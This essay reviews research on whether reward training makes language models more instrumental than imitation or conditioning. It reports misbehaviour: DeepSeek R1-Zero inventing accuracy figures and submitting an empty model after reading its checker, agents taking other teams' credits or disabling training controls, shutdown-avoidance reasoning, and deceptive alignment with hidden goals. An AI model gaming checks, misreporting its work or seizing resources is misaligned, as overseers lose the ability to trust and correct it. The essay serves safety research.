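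The bigger problem is that the baseline was already trained to imitate reward-trained models before OLMo-3 received any reward of its own. The supervised stage used reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which their developers had trained by reinforcement learning. In the preference stage, the better answers came from Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Even the base model's pretraining included, near the end, reasoning from OpenAI's o4-mini.

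The study therefore compares a model that copied reward-trained models with the same model after direct reward training. If the copied models, QwQ and R1, tend to reason about avoiding shutdown, some of the 25% may come from them. Alparslan and colleagues did not test the base model, so we can't tell whether the supervised stage raised or lowered the rate. The preference stage is also hard to classify as training with or without reward, because its objective is derived from reward maximisation with a KL penalty, but the model receives no reward for its own answers.

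### Why earlier studies pointed the other way

Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, pursue instrumental goals more than models trained on human feedback. Their comparison suggested that they do, as the researchers had expected.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. He and colleagues compared two kinds of reward training, since training on human feedback normally uses a reward too. Their models also differed in size, data and safety training. Alparslan and colleagues compared training stages within one model family, but their result depends on when training stops. At step 200, the rate was nearly double the supervised model's, but the Allen Institute released a different checkpoint.

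Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) asked models about their desires. According to Ngo and colleagues, larger models and models with more training on human feedback expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. This is some evidence that reward training can make models express instrumental goals more. But human raters in 2022 and OLMo-3's checkers in 2025 rewarded different things, so there is no reason to expect the same effect from both.

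A stated desire is also weak evidence of instrumental behaviour. A model can say that it would like more computing power because the people and fictional machines in its training data say such things, and it gives up nothing by saying so. Alparslan and colleagues point out the reverse problem, that a model might stop expressing deceptive reasoning but still reason the same way.

### How much depends on the prompt

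Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran InstrumentalEval on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 at two sizes. Base has only been pretrained, Instruct has been trained to follow instructions, and Thinking has had further training for long reasoning. Each scenario ended with a short suffix telling the model either to put its objective first and protect its ability to act, or to be transparent and accept being overridden. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5.2, labelled the answers instrumental.

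| Qwen3 model | With the encouraging suffix | With the discouraging suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

At both sizes, the post-trained models gave more instrumental answers than the base model when the prompt's suffix encouraged such answers, and fewer when it discouraged them. Whether post-training appears to make models more or less instrumental therefore depends on the suffix. The simplest reading is that post-training taught the models to follow prompts. Hoscilowicz did not test the scenarios without a suffix, so the results don't show how the models behave without one.

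The base models' figures are also less reliable because Hoscilowicz left out nonsensical answers, which only the base models gave. The 4B base model's rate of 65.91% on a test with 76 scenarios is possible only as 29 answers out of 44, so the judge must have thrown out a large share of its answers. The scenarios that a base model can answer may not be typical of the rest.

These results make the OLMo-3 figures harder to interpret. Some of InstrumentalEval's scenarios encourage the behaviour they test for, as the question about unnoticed steps does. OLMo-3 got better at following precise instructions during reinforcement learning, with its score on one test rising from 75.9 to 88.2. If it had simply become more likely to follow the scenarios' hints, its instrumental rate should have risen. The rate fell, so obedience to hints is unlikely to fully explain the results.

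### What models do when they can act

The first large comparison of this kind used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. An agent reads a scene, picks an action from a menu and earns points for reaching goals. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the most goals and behaved unethically most often. According to Ngo and colleagues, the models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

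This result fits the worry about reward training but is a poor test of it. The trained agents had learned to score points in such games, while the language models they competed against had only a prompt. One of those models, GPT-4, had already received reward training from human feedback. And if influence helps a character win, a better player will gain more of it. The games show that rewarding an agent for winning can teach it to take power where power helps it win, but not whether it would seek power elsewhere.

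*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares a more closely matched pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a flaw in the task setup in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

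In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. Its reasoning described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short. A questionnaire might not reveal this tendency, since a model that treats the shortcut as good time management could honestly answer that it doesn't cheat.

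Kunvar Thaman, who created the benchmark, calls this comparison observational because the two models' entire post-training differs. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also wasn't trained on the supervised examples that show a model how an assistant should behave, and either difference could explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also trained partly by reinforcement learning, never cheated on the same benchmark. Heavy reward training therefore doesn't always produce a high rate of cheating, at least on tasks of this difficulty. Cheating is also not the same as power-seeking, since R1-Zero's empty file earned it a pass but gave it no resources to use later.

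Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, test behaviour closer to power-seeking. Their agents do ordinary office work in a computer terminal, and each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent short of cloud credits can request an extension or take another team's credits without approval. An agent whose training run is about to end can save its progress or disable the controls that would stop it. A program then checks the files and accounts, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent says about itself.

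Ten models took a forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Blocking the official procedure, so that the agent could finish the job only by taking the shortcut, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more attempts out of 210. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

Two of the conditions help separate instrumental action from habit. Both permit the shortcut, but the shortcut helps complete the task in only one. An agent that takes the shortcut only when it helps passes the same kind of test as the delivery robot that stops charging once it has a week-long battery. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still caution that taking a shortcut needn't reflect any plan against human interests.

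All ten models had been through post-training, so the 5.1% can't be compared with a rate from before post-training. The figure does suggest that rates from written scenarios are a poor guide to how often agents take such steps in ordinary work. OLMo-3's final model gave instrumental answers more than twice as often as these agents took shortcuts, though the models and situations were different.

### Ability and inclination

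Reward training also changes what a model can do, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. Base models rarely manage long tasks with tools, so one might leave another team's credits alone only because it never finds the command to move them. An improvement in ability after training would then look like a stronger inclination to take resources.

Greater ability can also make a model cheat less. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took more shortcuts when procedures were blocked and they couldn't succeed honestly. A weak model is in that position more often, because it may be unable to do a task that a strong model would only find slow. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Reward training that improves a model's honest work could therefore reduce its cheating without changing how willing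 it is to cheat when it gets stuck.

A loss of ability is unlikely to explain the fall in OLMo-3's instrumental answers, because its scores on most reasoning tests were higher after reinforcement learning than before it. But OLMo-3 only described what it would do in each scenario, so its answers don't show whether it could or would carry out those plans.

The missing experiment would compare equally capable models, trained with and without reward, acting in the same environment. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six OLMo-3 models that could be used for a partial version, because they went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning with no supervised or preference stage. Comparing them with the base model would remove two of the confounds in the checkpoint study, but the reward-trained models would still be more capable than the base model.

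The comparison therefore needs another model that reaches the same task scores by imitation alone. Its demonstrations would have to come from people or from models without reward training, because otherwise it would be imitating behaviour shaped by rewards. Such demonstrations are scarce for hard reasoning problems, which is partly why OLMo-3's developers used QwQ and R1. Experimenters could test both models on tasks like those in *Instrumental Choices*, matching them on how often each can finish honestly and varying whether the shortcut helps.

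## Is conditioning or imitation safer than reward training at equal performance?

Nobody has shown that conditioning or imitation is safer than reward training when the models perform equally well. Reward training with a KL penalty is mathematically a form of conditioning, so the two can lead to the same behaviour. Conditioning on a moderate score avoids favouring the very highest scores, which helps if those come from exploiting errors in the scorer. Imitation doesn't push a model towards actions its demonstrators would reject. But neither method rules out a hidden goal, and engineers who want more performance tend to give up these advantages.

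### Reward training as conditioning

Let π₀ be the base distribution, and suppose training maximises average reward minus the KL divergence from the base:

E[R(y)] − D(π‖π₀), with y drawn from π.

The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(R(y)) over all outputs. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get R(y) = ln π*(y) − ln π₀(y) + ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in ln π₀ and leaves

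E[R(y)] − D(π‖π₀) = ln Z − D(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. If the penalty has weight β, R/β replaces R throughout.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. Suppose a judge approves each output with probability e^((R − M)/β), where R is the output's reward, M is the highest possible reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The best policy is then the base model conditioned on the judge's approval. Halving β has the same effect as requiring approval from two such independent judges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a language model, along with prompting and supervised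 fine-tuning.

The identity describes only the optimum, which a real training run may not reach, and it doesn't apply to the many methods that drop the penalty.

### Two ways to reach the same return

Conditioning on a fixed return uses a stricter judge, who approves every output that meets the target and rejects the rest. In the earlier example, the three actions always return 0, 5 and 10, and their base probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

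| Method | Chance of 0, 5, 10 | Average return | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on at least 5 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 5.5 | 2.30 nats |
| Reward training, same average return | 0.29, 0.32, 0.39 | 5.5 | 1.51 nats |
| Reward training, same divergence | 0.16, 0.28, 0.56 | 7.0 | 2.30 nats |
| Condition on exactly 10 | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 4.61 nats |

With a KL penalty, the reward-trained optimum has the lowest divergence from the base policy of any policy with its average return, because a policy with the same return and lower divergence would do better on the objective. But at an average return of 5.5, the reward-trained policy takes the top-scoring action 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the conditioned policy. If that action exploits a gap in the scorer, the conditioned policy is safer even though it is further from the base policy.

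The comparison reverses if the exploit is the action that returns 5, because the conditioned policy then uses it 90% of the time and the reward-trained policy 32%. The case for conditioning on a moderate score therefore depends on exploits being concentrated among the highest scores. That is plausible when a scorer sometimes makes very large errors, but exploits can also earn moderate scores.

Supporters of conditioning compare a high but regularly achieved target to a quantiliser. They concede that the advantage shrinks as the target becomes more extreme, and that Veedrac's worry about highly optimised plans then applies to both methods. Prompting for a target of exactly 10 gives the same policy as reward training with a vanishing penalty. In practice, engineers who use reward training inspect samples and stop when the model starts to fool the scorer, so they don't always pursue the highest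 score.

### What repeated conditioning converges to

Marks's online scheme was meant to improve performance without requiring an extreme score in any one round. Whether repeated rounds stay moderate depends on how the raters judge the outputs.

Suppose raters approve output y with probability a(y), and engineers retrain the model on its approved outputs. If the model reproduces them exactly, k rounds give a policy proportional to

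π₀(y) a(y)^k = π₀(y) e^(k ln a(y)).

This is the optimum of reward training with a reward of ln a(y) and a penalty weight of 1/k. Each round therefore weakens the implicit penalty, although no training step includes an explicit one.

If raters approve one plan 90% of the time and another 80%, and the two start out equally common, the first is 3.2 times as common after 10 rounds and about 360 times as common after 50. If the raters instead approve every plan above a fixed standard, the ratio between two approved plans never changes, and the model's plans get no better than a typical approved plan.

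A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggests asking separately whether training uses the agent's own new episodes, whether it can credit individual states, and whether it converges to a sharp optimum. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores based on human judgements.) These questions are more useful than arguing about which methods count as reinforcement learning. Filtered imitation can converge to a sharp optimum when the model trains on its own episodes, while a single round of conditioning on fixed data doesn't.

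### Variety and agency

Conditioning also preserves variety, which matters to a user who wants ten different story openings. Under reward training with no KL penalty, a model that always repeats one top-scoring answer earns the same expected reward as one that alternates among several. Prediction training would penalise the repetition if the data contained all of those answers.

The KL-penalised optimum also preserves some variety. It multiplies the base probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so if the base model writes three prose openings for every one in verse, and both get the same reward, the ratio stays at three to one. The optimum loses variety where rewards differ, and with a small β even a slight difference in reward changes the ratio greatly.

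Early evidence was misleading. In 2022, researchers noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave unusually uniform answers, and some blamed RLHF. But OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning, and introduced RLHF with its successor, text-davinci-003. A reply under Christiano's post attributes almost all the reported differences from base models to supervised fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data included the model's own highly rated answers, though, the training resembled a round of expert iteration, so the case doesn't cleanly separate imitation from reward training.

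A related claim is that RLHF trains an agent that steers text towards results it prefers, while a conditioned model only predicts how different people would write. Critics reply that both methods produce policies, and they see no evidence that reward training inherently produces agents while fine-tuning on the work of capable people doesn't.

The identity supports the critics, at least on behaviour. The factor e^(R/β) can describe either an agent steering the text or a judge approving it, and the outputs are the same either way. Any difference would have to appear where training hasn't determined the behaviour, such as on unfamiliar prompts.

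### Asking for work that only an AI could do

Hubinger and colleagues make the most detailed case for conditioning, which they consider the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they expect it to be easier to train a model that really has it than one that has most other objectives. The predictor they want chooses each output only for its accuracy. It wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to make its later predictions easier, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

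That exception creates the main hazard. A model prompted with part of a document must infer what kind of world and author would have produced it. If the prompt implies a result far beyond what people can do, the most likely author may be a powerful AI. The model would then predict what that AI would write, including any deception. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could be unsafe even if the predictor has only human-level ability, since a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence wouldn't be trustworthy either.

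Suppose half of AI-written papers on some problem are as good as the top 1% of human papers, and one AI paper in ten contains a major breakthrough, compared with one human paper in a million. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an AI wrote a paper of that quality, and the probability that an AI wrote a paper with a major breakthrough.

| Share of all papers written by AI | Paper at the level of the human top 1% | Major breakthrough |
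|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 1% | 34% | 99.9% |

When AI authors are rare, it is fairly safe to ask a model for very good human work, but not for a breakthrough. As AI authors become more common, even asking for human work carries some risk. AI systems write far more text now than they did when Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in January 2023, so recent training data makes an AI author a more reasonable prediction. The risk arises only if the model predicts a harmful AI author, and most of them may be harmless.

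Hubinger and colleagues would try to condition the model on people doing the work without AI. They suggest labelling training documents with their date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source. A future date makes advanced research more plausible but also allows for more powerful AI authors, while a present date makes the research so unlikely that the model's predictions might be based on strange assumptions. The predictions might instead be based on a world where human research is simply further ahead, which would limit the danger.

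Another limit is that engineers can condition only on what the data could show, much as reward training can reinforce only what the scorer detects. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote a report claiming to present a full solution. The prompt had selected for a document that makes this claim, but the claim could still be false.

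Reward training doesn't avoid the problem of AI authors. If raters give breakthroughs a high reward, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every breakthrough in the base distribution, whether the model predicts a human or an AI as its author.

### What imitation protects against

The simplest argument for imitation is that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't. Suppose the delivery robot could save two minutes by driving through a school playground, which no courier would do. Reward training would reinforce the shortcut if the robot ever tried it and the score didn't count the danger. Imitation training would make the robot less likely to take the shortcut.

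This protection depends on how well the demonstrators behave. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) points out that as language models get better at imitating their data, they also reproduce its undesirable behaviour more closely. It proposes adding a reward that distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones, so that the model imitates only some aspects of the data. An error in that reward could then affect the imitator too.

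A reply under Christiano's post distinguishes creative misbehaviour from deceptive alignment, where a model hides a goal of its own. In the first, training selects for actions that get a high reward, and some of those actions disempower people. In the second, an AI with an ambitious goal chooses low-loss actions as a means to that goal. An AI trained by imitation could do this too, by imitating accurately, so removing the reward directly addresses only the first problem. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation training would also erode a hidden goal, but nobody has tested this on a model capable of having one.

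Conditioning on outcomes can lose the protection of plain imitation. The same thread contrasts predicting demonstrations in a lab with asking a model of web text what action leads to some consequence, or what a future AI would write. The reply calls those prompts "radically less safe". An engineer who needs such prompts to match a reward-trained model's performance is no longer relying on the demonstrators' restraint.

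### Does the training method leave a trace?

Two models that give identical outputs might still differ internally in ways that affect safety. One commenter under Christiano's post imagines training a language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward from probes that estimate its truthfulness from its internal activity. A second model then learns to copy the first one's outputs perfectly. The commenter expects the first model to score as more truthful on the probes, because its training rewarded high probe scores.

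The example shows that a model's outputs needn't reveal everything training has done to it. But the reward in the example depends directly on the model's internal activity, while most reward training scores only the outputs. The commenter also claims more broadly that prediction training corrects any bias in a model's probabilities, including a bias that serves a goal. On this view, a conditioned model might simulate a harmful agent but would have no goal of its own that worked against its users.

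One reply asks what useful intervention this would make possible, since both kinds of model produce actions with predictable effects. Another points out that people know what each model was optimised for, log loss in one case and reward in the other, but not what either network is itself optimising.

The broader claim is also weakest for the highest target scores, because prediction training corrects errors only on examples in the training data. If only one episode in a million reaches the requested score, the model has had very little correction for that prompt. The claim is more convincing for a moderate target with thousands of examples.

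### Making the comparison fair

Christiano thinks the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation or conditioning, at a fixed level of usefulness, is "probably false".

Christiano is uncertain whether conditioning or imitation is safer than reward training at equal performance. He suspects that the differences are small and wants experiments to settle the question. He also doubts that the questionnaires researchers were giving language models at the time could show how risky the models were.

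The comparison should hold performance equal because plain imitation often performs worse than reward training. Engineers can close the gap with a larger imitator, better demonstrators or more selection among outputs. But a larger model may have more hidden abilities, and more selection favours outputs that score highly, as reward training does. A smaller reward-trained model could therefore be safer than a larger imitator that performs equally well.

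The type of reward matters too. Suppose a dispatcher scores a proposed route before the robot leaves, and training uses that score whatever happens on the trip. The robot then gets no reward for tampering with the delivery scanner. Some researchers think this kind of training is about as safe as imitation and would perform better. The robot could still learn to describe its routes in ways that mislead the dispatcher, particularly if the two discuss each plan at length.

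Khalaf and colleagues (2025) and Aouad and colleagues (2026) compared methods at matched divergence, but they measured reward, so their results don't show whether the methods differ in how often a model takes resources it doesn't need or hides a goal. *HexIt* (2026) compared expert iteration with policy gradients on the same task, but the resulting policies performed very differently.

If a conditioned policy had the same average reward and the same divergence as the KL-penalised optimum, the two policies would be identical, because they would score equally well on an objective that has only one optimum. Any difference in safety would then have to come from how the networks behave outside the situations used to match them. An experimenter who matches only the return will find differences like those in the three-action example, and whether they favour conditioning depends on the scores the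 harmful actions receive.
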